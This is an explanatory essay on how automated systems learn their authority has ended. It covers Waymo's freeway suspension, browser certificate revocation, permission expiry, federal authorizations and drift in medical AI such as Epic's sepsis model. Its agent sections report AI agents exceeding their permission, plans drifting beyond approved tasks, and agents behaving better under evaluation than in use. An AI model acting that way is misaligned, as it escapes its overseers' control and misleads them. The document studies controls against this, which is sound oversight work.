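The DMV imposed its freeway restriction on 11 November and announced it on the 17th. The order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It continues to test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The California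 restriction was still in force on 18 November. Waymo has also recalled its whole driverless fleet.

The incursions after the July return show that the June software fix was incomplete, but it is hard to tell how much it helped. Waymo reported at least 13 incursions in the roughly six months before the May pause, and the DMV cited three in the roughly three months after the return. The 13 happened on only three days and the latest three on one day, so there are far too few separate occasions to compare. The most useful figure would be how many closures the cars passed without entering, but nobody has published it.

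### Did the cars leave their operating domain?

The recall reports don't mention Waymo's declared ODD, and the public statements from the DMV and Waymo about the restriction don't say whether that ODD included closed work zones. The DMV should know, because an applicant has to identify its ODD and list restricted conditions. The applicant must also send the ODD to local authorities.

The available evidence is mixed on whether freeway construction zones were inside the cars' ODD. Waymo described the problem to Quartz as one of "performance around freeway construction zones", which suggests that the cars were supposed to handle them. The new software also slows a car inside a zone, but this doesn't show that the zones were in the ODD, because developers should also plan for what a car does outside it. The operational changes were meant to keep cars out of planned closures, as one would expect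 if those closures were outside the ODD, but they would also make sense if the closures were inside it and the cars handled them badly.

A car that passes a work zone in an open lane could well be inside its operating domain, while a car among the workers in a closed lane could be outside it. If the closed lanes were outside the domain, at least 16 cars drove themselves where Waymo should have designed them to be unable to. If the closed lanes were inside it, the safety case should have shown that the cars could handle them, but the cars could not do so reliably.

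It is much clearer that the cars lacked authority for the incursions, even if they stayed within their declared domain. A lane closure applies to ordinary traffic whatever a company's ODD says, and a DMV permit doesn't override it. Waymo would also have had to design its cars to obey traffic law, subject to a narrow exception for safety.

The November restriction makes the boundary simpler, because the cars had trouble recognising closed lanes but can check on a map whether a road is a freeway. A stricter limit is useful if the system can detect it more reliably, as with the drone in the York guidance that treated moderate wind as too strong. But the restriction also excludes every freeway trip on which no closure would have caused trouble.

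### Fewer crashes and an imminent hazard

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. The company says the cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse. Sataua contrasts these figures with the DMV's finding that Waymo's freeway operations were an imminent hazard, though the figures and the finding can both be right because they measure different things.

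Waymo's figures measure past harm, averaged over many roads. Suppose human drivers would have had four injury crashes per million miles (an invented number). Over 270 million miles, they would have had 1,080, and Waymo's cars, with 82.0% fewer, would have had about 194. If a Waymo car had injured a road worker in one more crash, the reduction would have been 81.9%. An average can't settle whether a car is inside its domain, and the data behind this one end more than four months before the Burlingame incursion.

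Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's current software and vehicles may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. He also pointed out that remote staff help the cars when they have problems. The crash rate therefore depends on both the cars and their human support, and it could change if each member of staff had to look after more cars.

The DMV's finding concerns future harm on one kind of road. Its spokesman, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, attributed the order to "recurring incursions" into active construction zones where workers, vehicles and equipment are present, and said the traffic break also contributed. Waymo stressed that the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but an imminent hazard doesn't require a prior injury.

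It does require a "substantial likelihood" of severe injury, but the rules don't give a number for this. Even if none of the 16 known incursions hurt anyone, the chance of a severe injury in each could be anywhere from near zero to 17%, at 95% confidence. (This treats the incursions as independent, so the true upper limit is higher.) The probability of at least one severe injury in another 16 incursions would be about 56% if the chance in each were one in 20, but 1.6% if it were one in 1,000. The statement that KQED quotes doesn't include an estimate, so outsiders can't check how the DMV judged the likelihood.

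The restriction might itself cause injuries. Passengers who can't take a Waymo on the freeway may go by human-driven car, and if the 82% reduction applied to freeways, some of them would be hurt in crashes that Waymo would have avoided. This is a serious objection, but the published total doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on freeways. The DMV also had reason to act before this was known, because the same kind of failure had returned after a recall meant to fix it, and it endangers road workers, who haven't chosen to ride in the cars.

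The objection is a better argument for a short restriction. According to Paoletto, Waymo must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it can resume. The DMV could set a measurable target, such as that cars enter no more than one in 1,000 of the closures they pass. By the 3/n rule, Waymo's cars would have to pass about 3,000 independent closures without entering any to show this. Waymo could collect that evidence during its freeway tests with a specialist on board, as long as it counted every entry the specialist had to prevent.

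### Who noticed each lapse first?

Published accounts of the incidents don't always say who first noticed them:

| Lapse | Who noticed at the time | Next recorded response |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp closures in Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | Not stated | Waymo's committee began its review on 20 April |
| Closed lanes in the Bay Area, 18 May | Probably a passenger and police | Waymo's committee met on 19 May |
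| Closure on US 101, 5 November | Not stated | The DMV restricted the permits on 11 November |
| Traffic break on I-280, 6 or 10 November | Highway Patrol officers and a person filming | The DMV cited it in the same restriction |

The cars apparently did not detect the Phoenix closures, since the recall report says they did not recognise the signs. The report does not rule out that, in May, some cars detected the construction zone and drove in anyway.

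ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports Elliot Slade's account of a trip on Highway 101 in May, when his Waymo drove through construction cones and then sped up, with police following. This was probably one of the seven cars in the recall report, although the account doesn't give the exact date. A passenger in that position can see that something is wrong long before a safety committee meets, but needs a quick way to make the car stop safely.

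Waymo's committee reacted within a day of the five Phoenix incursions and the seven in the Bay Area, but took nine days to begin reviewing the single Phoenix incursion on 11 April. The recall report doesn't make clear whether the company learned of that incident at once and waited, or only discovered it later. If Waymo discovered it later, the first car's failure to recognise the closure also delayed information that might have kept the next five out.

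The officers on I-280 could see the problem, but Potter reports that the Highway Patrol said it had no contact with Waymo about the incident before or afterwards. Potter also notes that no citation was reported. A video of the encounter drew more than 3.3 million views, so the DMV may have learned as much about this lapse from the public as from any official channel.

There is no sign that the DMV was the first to notice any of the four. Its new rules let it demand information about departures from an ODD, for example after a credible report from the public or an online post. But the regular reports it receives from deployed fleets cover collisions, immobilised vehicles, certain system failures and miles driven. A car that speeds through a closed work zone without hitting anything or stopping might not appear as an incident in any of them.

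The DMV could close much of this gap by requiring companies to report every known entry into a closed road, along with the number of closures their cars passed correctly. A company could find entries its cars did not detect by comparing their routes with the road agency's records of planned closures. Emergency closures would be harder to check because officers may set them up and remove them before anyone records them.

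### Britain and the United Nations

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State authorises a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally in specified locations and circumstances. The Secretary of State can also vary, suspend or withdraw that authorisation. An *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to meet the requirements. A separate licensed operator oversees journeys in which nobody on board is ready to take over.

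The Act also requires the government to monitor how well authorised vehicles perform overall, and it provides for inspectors to investigate incidents to find causes rather than assign blame. On paper, Britain therefore relies less than California on companies and bystanders to reveal problems, but the system is unproven in service. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but in 2025 the government said it aimed for full implementation only in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

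The UN regulations adopted in June 2026 cover approval of the driving system, not permission to run a service. A manufacturer has to support its safety case with an audited safety management system and tests, then monitor its vehicles in use and report problems to the authorities. One regulation is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals under an agreement the United States hasn't joined. A new regulation under that agreement can't take effect until at least six months after the UN notifies the member countries, so this one could not have been in force by early December 2026.

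An approval authority can withdraw approval if vehicles no longer conform to the approved type. However, a car that drives into a closed lane may conform exactly to that type. National regulators will still need ways to restrict where such a car can operate, and in-service reports will help them only if the manufacturer knows that the car entered the lane.

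## How does a running system learn that its authority has ended?

A regulator can withdraw a fleet's permission instantly, but the cars keep driving until a message reaches them or a timer runs out. If authority lasts until it is revoked, someone has to send each car a message, and a car that doesn't receive it keeps driving without permission. Authority can instead expire after a set time unless the car receives a renewal, but then a lost renewal stops the car even when nobody wanted it to stop.

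A car that receives no messages can't tell whether its permission has been withdrawn or the network has failed. The designer has to decide in advance whether the car should then stop, possibly while it is still authorized, or keep driving, possibly without permission.

### Revoked certificates on the web

Web browsers have tried both designs on a very large scale. When someone opens a secure website, the site presents a *certificate*, a signed file in which a *certificate authority* confirms that the site's cryptographic key belongs to that web address. Anyone who steals the key can impersonate the site, so the certificate authority has to revoke the certificate rather than wait for it to expire, which could take up to 398 days when Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) appeared.

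*Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on the web security blog ImperialViolet, describes two ways for a browser to learn that a certificate has been revoked. A *certificate revocation list* contains the serial numbers of certificates an authority has revoked. With the *Online Certificate Status Protocol* (OCSP), the browser asks the authority about a single certificate when it needs the answer.

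An online check can fail even when nothing is wrong with the certificate. Before a guest logs in, for example, hotel Wi-Fi often blocks everything except its own login page, so the browser can't reach the certificate authority's server. If the browser required a response from that server, the guest could never log in. Browsers therefore usually accepted the certificate when the check failed, which Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* calls a *soft fail*. In a *hard fail*, the browser rejects the certificate.

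Soft fail has a serious weakness, because an attacker who can impersonate a site can often block the check as well. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares soft fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". According to a comment in Mozilla's bug tracker, network errors cause about 10% of online checks to fail, so a browser that required an answer (hard fail) would reject about that share of the sites it checked.

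Even a successful check can return an out-of-date answer. Status answers usually stay valid for several days, so an attacker can save one from before the revocation and present it afterwards (ImperialViolet, 2014).

Website owners could request a form of hard fail called Must-Staple, in which the site itself supplies a recent status answer and the browser refuses to connect without one. Must-Staple was never widely adopted. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, a notice from the large certificate authority Let's Encrypt, attributes this to a lack of browser support and to web server software that created serious risks of downtime. Let's Encrypt scheduled its online status service to end on 6 August 2025, mainly because each request revealed which site somebody was visiting. The service had been answering about 12 billion requests a day, according to *The Slow Death of OCSP*.

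One replacement for online checks is to send browsers a list of revoked certificates in advance. Firefox updates its list every 12 hours and checks certificates against the local copy. An attacker would have to block these updates continuously from the moment of revocation, but would have to block an online check only during the attack. The full revocation lists were difficult to send because they come to about 300 MB, so Mozilla compressed the information to an average of 300 kB a day. Chrome's list was twice that size in August 2025 but covered only about 1% of revocations. Leaving out revocations that seem unimportant is risky because about half of all revocations have no stated reason.

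The other replacement is to make certificates expire sooner. Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last 160 hours, or just over six days (Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). Industry rules let such certificates omit revocation information, according to webhosting.today's *Let's Encrypt changes its root certificates on May 13* (2026). Most Let's Encrypt certificates still last 90 days, but the industry maximum will fall to 47 days in March 2029 (Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*).

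Expiry is slower than a working revocation list. A thief could use a stolen six-day certificate for up to 160 hours, while a Firefox user with working updates should receive the revocation within about 12 hours after it is listed. But expiry doesn't depend on a message getting through. A driverless fleet could send an immediate revocation message and also set a short expiry in case the message gets lost.

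Fleets usually have no attacker blocking their messages, but soft fail could still be unsafe in an emergency, because a fire or earthquake that leads officials to close streets may also overload the phone network.

### Choosing how long a permission lasts

Suppose each car's permission lasts 10 minutes and the car needs 30 seconds to stop. If the regulator withdraws authority just after a renewal, the car can drive without authority for up to 10.5 minutes, or about 11 miles at 65 mph. If the withdrawal is equally likely at any point between renewals, the average is 5.5 minutes, or about 6 miles.

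Shorter permissions reduce this distance but make the fleet more vulnerable to network failures. The table assumes that each car renews only when its permission runs out, and that renewal times are spread evenly across the fleet:

| Permission lasts | Longest driving without authority | Distance at 65 mph | Effect of a one-minute outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 11.4 miles | Stops about a tenth of the cars |
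| 1 minute | 1.5 minutes | 1.6 miles | Stops the whole fleet |

A better design is to renew well before the permission expires. A car could hold a 10-minute permission but request a new one every minute, and stop at once if the server refuses. While the network works, the car drives for at most 1.5 minutes after its authority ends. If the network fails, the car can continue until its last permission expires, so it can keep driving through an outage of up to about nine minutes.

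More generally, let L be how long a permission lasts, r the time between renewals and s the time needed to stop. Then

**longest outage the fleet can survive = L − r**

**longest driving without authority during an outage = L + s.**

Increasing L, the length of each permission, increases both the length of outage a fleet can drive through and the time it can keep driving after losing its authority. A fleet that can drive through a nine-minute outage can also drive for at least nine minutes after losing its authority, if the withdrawal comes during the outage. Ten-minute permissions would therefore be a poor backstop for California's emergency zones, where a company has two minutes to tell its cars to leave.

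The number of messages shouldn't be an obstacle. If all 4,488 of Waymo's recalled cars renewed their authority every minute, the server would handle about 75 requests a second, compared with roughly 140,000 a second for Let's Encrypt's old certificate status service. Making sure that the server and the phone network almost never fail is harder.

The formulas leave out several delays. If the safest response is to take the next exit and that exit is three minutes away, s is three minutes instead of 30 seconds. A car whose clock is two minutes behind will stop two minutes late. And if the operator's server issues the renewals, it will keep issuing them until somebody at the company enters the regulator's decision. If that takes six hours, it hardly matters whether permissions last one minute or ten.

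### Between the check and the action

A permission can also end after a system checks it but before the system acts on it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) takes an example from the security organisation OWASP. A purchasing program gets approval for an order, and the user then lowers the spending limit. The program completes the purchase anyway because it still holds the earlier approval.

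Repeating the check just before the purchase shortens the gap between them, but closing it requires making the check and the action a single step that nothing can interrupt. A company's own database can do this by comparing the approval's version number with the current one and recording the payment in the same transaction. An outside bank that has no access to the version numbers might accept the payment just after the limit changes. Once that acceptance is irrevocable, withdrawing the approval can't stop the payment.

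A car can't close the gap this way because driving takes time. If the next freeway exit is 3 miles past the ramp, the car needs almost three minutes to reach it at 65 mph. A permission with one minute left is valid at the ramp but will expire well before the exit. The car should therefore enter only if its permission will last until it can leave. It also needs a plan for getting off the road safely if someone revokes the permission on the way.

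### "Authorization to operate" in the US government

Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), a named senior official in a US federal agency, the *authorizing official*, decides whether to grant a computer system an *authorization to operate*. The official reviews evidence about the system's security and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This includes risk to the agency's operations and assets, to individuals, to other organisations and to the country, according to extracts published by Rise8, a software company. The official may refuse an authorisation, and guidance for the authorisation step (2016) from NIST, the US standards agency, discusses rescinding one after it has been granted.

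An authorisation decision applies to a system with a defined *authorization boundary*. According to Ad Hoc, a government contractor, agencies identify the types of information inside this boundary at the start of the process. If an agency authorised a benefits website and later connected it to another company's chatbot, the decision would not automatically cover the chatbot. An agency can also accept another organisation's evidence and grant an "authorization to use" that organisation's system. This saves work, but somebody still has to check that the agency will use the system in similar conditions.

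An authorisation traditionally had a termination date, after which the agency needed a new one. The White House budget office wanted agencies to monitor risk continuously, and told NIST to publish guidance on ongoing assessment and authorisation. NIST published *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) and included the material in the 2018 framework. That version relies more on continuous monitoring and adds a task for ongoing authorisation (NIST, 2021). Some agencies and contractors call the same process "continuous authorization to operate" (ATARC, *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook*, 2025).

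A fresh decision can come at a set time or after a particular event. Federal News Network's *NIST tells agencies how to get ready for continuous monitoring* lists NIST's possible triggers, which include:

- new information about threats, vulnerabilities or their impact
- a rise in the number of weaknesses that monitoring finds
- new missions or business requirements.

A new mission can invalidate the old decision even if the system has no new weaknesses, much as a new route could invalidate the hospital shuttle's permit.

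Ongoing authorisation should reveal problems sooner than a review every few years, but a missed review doesn't automatically end the authorisation unless the agency adds its own rule. This is because the framework, as Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization* quotes it, instructs officials to set a review frequency in place of a termination date. Even when an authorisation does expire, the server keeps running unless someone switches it off or has connected the official's decision to a technical control such as an expiring certificate.

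### Agents that create their own subgoals

An *AI agent* is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a payment system. The person who delegates the task usually approves the goal but not every step, so the agent may add subgoals that nobody approved. Agents at AI laboratories have already exceeded their permission, as a later section describes.

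*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent diagnosing a failed software release. The agent may select an unreviewed version of the software, and it may send customer traffic to the selected version, but it must not do both until that version has been reviewed. A simple list of permitted actions would allow each step, because the second is dangerous only after the first.

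In this design, the person first approves a *task contract* that a computer can check. The contract specifies the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden outcomes, the resources the agent may use, and the duties it must complete, such as a review. When the agent proposes a subgoal, a separate program checks every sequence of actions the subgoal would allow, disregarding the agent's own explanation of why the subgoal is acceptable. The program repeats the check just before each action takes effect. If the policy or relevant facts have changed since an approval, the task pauses until the program has checked it again.

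Zhu and Wang tested this on 48 pairs of cases. In each pair, one plan stayed within the approved task and the other drifted beyond it. All the controls in the table let the 48 acceptable plans finish, but they differed on the plans that drifted:

| Control | Drifted plans stopped in time (out of 48) | Plans that reached a forbidden outcome |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 4 | 33 |
| Check of the final outcome only | 4 | 33, all detected afterwards |
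| Check of the whole sequence of actions | 37 | 0 |
| Full method | 48 | 0 |

The sequence check prevented every forbidden outcome, but it allowed 11 drifted plans that broke other rules. Five used resources outside the task, five relied on an out-of-date approval, and one combined subgoals without the required evidence. A system can therefore follow a permitted sequence of actions after its permission has lapsed, and only a check on the approval's age or version will reveal this.

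These results come from constructed cases, and no language model generated the plans. Zhu and Wang took tasks from public benchmarks for half of the 48 scenarios, but wrote the drift themselves. They also ran 16 of the cases through the tool-calling software in each of two public test environments and got the same decisions. This shows that the method can work with existing software, but not how often it would stop a real agent from exceeding its authority. The 48 drifted plans weren't a random sample, so they don't support any estimate of the method's failure rate. Even if they had been, having no failures would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 6%.

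The method also needs a task that someone can describe precisely. "Sort out my travel" would have to become a list of permitted bookings, accounts and spending limits that the person approves. A language model could draft the list, but any mistake in the approved version would become part of the agent's authority. The test program blocked any subgoal with more than 256 possible continuations, so more open-ended tasks would need a different way to check them. The method also can't control actions that bypass it or undo a physical action that has already happened.

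### Making authority depend on current evidence

Shajari's proposal would reduce an agent's authority when the evidence for trusting it no longer fits the situation. It distinguishes evidence that is *valid*, such as a genuine and unexpired test result, from evidence that is *applicable* to current conditions. The shuttle's March test results would still be valid after the council moved the crossing, but no longer applicable to that part of the route.

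The agent's owner sets a ceiling on what it may do. Software identifies which evidence is valid and applicable, then determines which claims about the agent that evidence supports. A policy translates those claims into permissions below the ceiling. Whenever the permissions change, a version number called the *authority epoch* increases by one. A gateway rejects any action approved under an earlier epoch, although the agent can ask for approval again.

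Shajari built a prototype for a trading agent with a simulated broker. The owner set a limit of $30,000 per order, but the evidence initially justified live orders of only up to $10,000 without human approval. When market conditions became unfamiliar, the agent could no longer place live orders. It could propose practice orders of up to $1,000, subject to human approval. The agent regained its earlier authority when the market returned to normal.

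In another test, the system approved an order, then reduced the agent's authority before the order went through. The gateway rejected the order, and the simulated broker never received it. Changing a dashboard's colour theme did not affect the agent's authority.

The permissions depended on the policy as well as the evidence. Under the same unfamiliar market conditions, a cautious policy banned live trading, while a more permissive one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. Someone still had to decide how much risk to accept, as an authorizing official does for a government system.

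This comes close to making the shuttle's authority depend on whether it is in its operating domain. But in the tests, the system did not have to detect that the market had changed, which is the hardest part, because the test program signalled the change. Shajari acknowledges that if nobody observes a change, the old authority stays in force. In a separate speed test, recalculating authority took less than four millionths of a second, excluding network delays and evidence collection. Noticing that a crossing has moved would take far longer than working out what the shuttle may still do.

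All the results come from software tests that Shajari wrote for the prototype. The tests don't compare it with simpler methods, such as short-lived permissions with a fresh check before each action. The gateway also can't control an order once it has reached an outside broker. Shajari raises two other problems that the prototype doesn't address. An agent might behave better during evaluation than in use, so valid and apparently applicable evidence could still be misleading. An attacker might create false signs of trouble to make the system withdraw an agent's authority, which is a reason to require confirmation of ambiguous warnings.

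### When the recorded permissions are wrong

A perfect connection to the permissions register is of limited use if the register is wrong. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that the people documented as having authority in an organisation may not be the ones who really make its decisions. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company's regional director must approve any discount above 10%. A new director takes over, but sales staff keep consulting the previous one, whom they trust. Nobody updates the pricing software, so it still recognises the previous director and would block the new one from approving a discount.

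The departments also calculate discounts differently: sales staff start from the list price, and finance staff from the price after standard terms. If a product lists at $100 and standard terms reduce it to $90, a further $9.50 off is a 9.5% discount to sales staff but about 10.6% to finance staff. An agent could correctly follow one department's rule and still, in the other's view, act without authority.

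Shariff proposes the *DNA-Coefficient*, a score for the difference between documented and actual authority. Researchers would compare recorded approvals with emails and customer notes, study who communicates with whom, and ask staff whom they would consult. Shariff has not yet tested the score and describes it as a research agenda. The score could show that the previous director still makes the decisions, but not whether that is legitimate. If the company wants the new director to decide, it should change how staff behave rather than configure the agent to copy them.

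If nobody sends the pricing software an update, the old director keeps access, which is a weakness of any permission that lasts until revoked. The company could make each entry in the register expire after, say, three months unless a manager confirms that the person still has the job. A manager who confirms every entry without checking would defeat this, so the company should also update the register as part of every job change.

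## What happens when a medical AI's patients or uses change?

A driverless car's permit restricts the company that runs the car, whereas a medical device's authorisation in the US mainly restricts the company that sells the device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device for an *intended use* (its general purpose) and for *indications for use* (the condition and patients it is for). A doctor may lawfully use the device on other patients or for another purpose, which is called *off-label use*.

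In medicine, a device's intended use corresponds to both its operating domain and its authority. It describes the conditions that the manufacturer's evidence should cover, and it limits what the manufacturer may market the device for. Off-label use can be permitted even when that evidence doesn't cover it. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of software that analyses images of skin lesions, which the manufacturer validated with one camera. If a doctor used a different camera, the test results might no longer apply, although the doctor would still be free to use the software. A hospital that checked only whether its staff were allowed to use a device would miss this gap in the evidence.

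### How the data shift

A device can also leave its domain while doctors use it exactly as the label describes. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, use the term *dataset shift* for a mismatch between the data developers used to build a model and the data it meets in use, when that mismatch makes the model perform worse. If x stands for what the model receives about a patient and y for whether the patient has the condition, there are three basic kinds:

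- In *covariate shift*, the mix of x changes, but patients with the same x are as likely as before to have the condition. An urban hospital might take over rural clinics and start seeing older patients.
- In *label shift*, the condition becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look the same to the model as before, and so do patients who don't. A seasonal illness can come close to this.
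- In *concept shift*, the same x comes to mean something different. Finlayson and colleagues note that statins made models of heart disease risk inaccurate, presumably because treated patients were safer than their records suggested.

Equipment and record-keeping can also cause shifts. One model for predicting hip fractures relied on which scanner and technician had produced the image. Some definitions changed when hospitals moved to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes, so a model built on the old codes might no longer be accurate. Hospitals also recorded more sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, after payment rules made that diagnosis more valuable.

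When label shift makes a condition rarer, a larger share of a model's alerts is false, as with the alarms of a car that seldom leaves its domain. A model's *sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of patients without it whom it doesn't flag. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied a model sold by the health-records company Epic Systems. Its sensitivity was 62% and its specificity 87.6%, and sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospital stays. The table keeps the first two numbers fixed and changes only how common sepsis is:

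| Stays with sepsis | Correct alerts per 10,000 stays | False alerts per 10,000 stays | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | 397 | 1,161 | 25.5% |
| 3.3% | 205 | 1,199 | 14.6% |
| 1.8% | 112 | 1,218 | 8.4% |

From the top row to the bottom row, the share of correct alerts falls by two thirds, but the total number of alerts falls by only about 15%. A hospital that tracked only sensitivity, specificity and the number of alerts might not notice the first drop. The cause is a change in the operational profile, as with the driverless car that met more work zones.

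The highest and lowest sepsis rates in the table come from two health systems that tested the same model in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. In Oregon, where the rate was 6.4%, 26% of alerts were correct, almost exactly the table's figure. In Cleveland, where the rate was 1.8%, 20% were correct rather than the table's 8%, because specificity there was 96%. Hospitals differ in more than how common a condition is, so the formula can't replace a local test.

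### The sepsis model that Michigan switched off

In April 2020, three to four weeks into treating COVID-19 patients, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model after nurses reported too many of them. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital's AI committee, explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that had once suggested bacterial sepsis was now more likely to mean COVID-19, a type of change called concept shift.

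*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the first COVID-19 cases. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

These figures don't show that the extra alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and the study didn't measure the alerts' accuracy. But the researchers point out that hospitals had designed their alert responses for bacterial sepsis, so even an accurate alert might have prompted the wrong response.

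A simple count might have revealed the change before the nurses' complaints led to a pause. In the eight weeks before the first cases, the share of patients with alerts stayed at 9% or 10%. It was 11% in the second week of the pandemic, 15% in the third and 21% in the fourth. A rule to investigate anything above 12% would have triggered in the third week, perhaps a week before Michigan acted. (These are totals for all 24 hospitals, so the timing at Michigan may have been different.)

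The model also had problems before the pandemic. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an *area under the curve* (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. AUROC is how often a model scores a patient with the condition above one without it, and guessing would give 0.5. Only 12% of alerts were correct, so staff would have to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model also missed 67% of sepsis cases, according to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung research institute.

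Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model had learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the test, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that mattered less to hospitals and patients. The model may have met its specification without doing what the hospital needed.

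A later study supports this explanation. When researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A model that depends on doctors' suspicions can become less accurate when doctors change how they order tests, even if the patients stay the same.

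After the 2020 pause, Michigan resumed using the model for live alerts before it moved to version 2 in late 2024. In the 2026 validation, version 2 did better than the original at all four health systems, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. Each health system had first adjusted the model using its own past patients, but the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases still ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

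### What hospitals can measure, and when

To calculate how many alerts were correct, a hospital has to wait until it knows what happened to the patients. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds during that time. The table gives three values for each measure, from validation, the first six months of use and the period after that:

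| What the system predicts | When the outcome is known | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis, from laboratory data | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| A bad outcome, from scans | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

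The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predicted risks are too extreme. If Kopanitsa fitted the slope together with the study's calibration intercept, then patients whose risk the sepsis model later put at 80% had an actual risk of about 63%. The model could still rank patients fairly well, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late.

Calibration is an earlier sign than AUROC, but both can only be measured once outcomes are known. The diagnosis system made at least 4,000 predictions a month, so it could make more than 7,000 while staff waited eight weeks for a result. Outcomes can also be misleading. Suppose an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early, and the patient never needs intensive care. If the hospital counts only transfers to intensive care, it will record the useful alert as false.

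Kopanitsa therefore also examined immediately available signals, such as how many of the model's inputs were missing and how late they arrived. These were more closely associated with worsening calibration than changes in the patients were. In checks that left out one system at a time, these signals explained an extra 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5% to 7% for changes in the patients. A clinical model's operating domain therefore seems to include how quickly nurses enter vital signs and laboratories return results, which a label describing only patients and diseases would omit. The associations don't prove that missing data caused the decline, and all four systems came from one organisation.

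The results also depend on what is counted. Tuttle and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. The share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%. A hospital that compared last year's figure from the first method with this year's figure from the second would see a sharp drop even if the system's performance had not changed.

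It is harder to find out how often hospitals catch drift. An association between missing data and poor calibration doesn't show how many declines an alarm would catch or how many alarms would be false. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists many technical methods for detecting drift but few reports of monitoring in practice, and it tests its own service in simulation.

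Slow drift may be especially easy to miss. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. For every 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, the model missed about one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in its early years. During this gradual decline, no single week would have looked as unusual as the first weeks of the pandemic.

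### Authorising changes in advance

A manufacturer that learns its model has drifted may want to retrain it, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA review. A *predetermined change control plan* lets FDA authorise specified changes in advance, when it reviews the device. Congress added these plans to the law in December 2022.

A plan has three parts. The first describes each proposed change. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining and testing the model, and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. If the retrained model fails the tests in the protocol, the manufacturer must not release that change. Updates can be automatic and can differ between hospitals.

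FDA gives the example of software that warns of instability in intensive-care patients. The manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within an agreed margin. The manufacturer then finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. It can release the version with fewer false alarms, but it needs a new review before it can advertise the model's ability to predict instability, because the plan didn't include that use.

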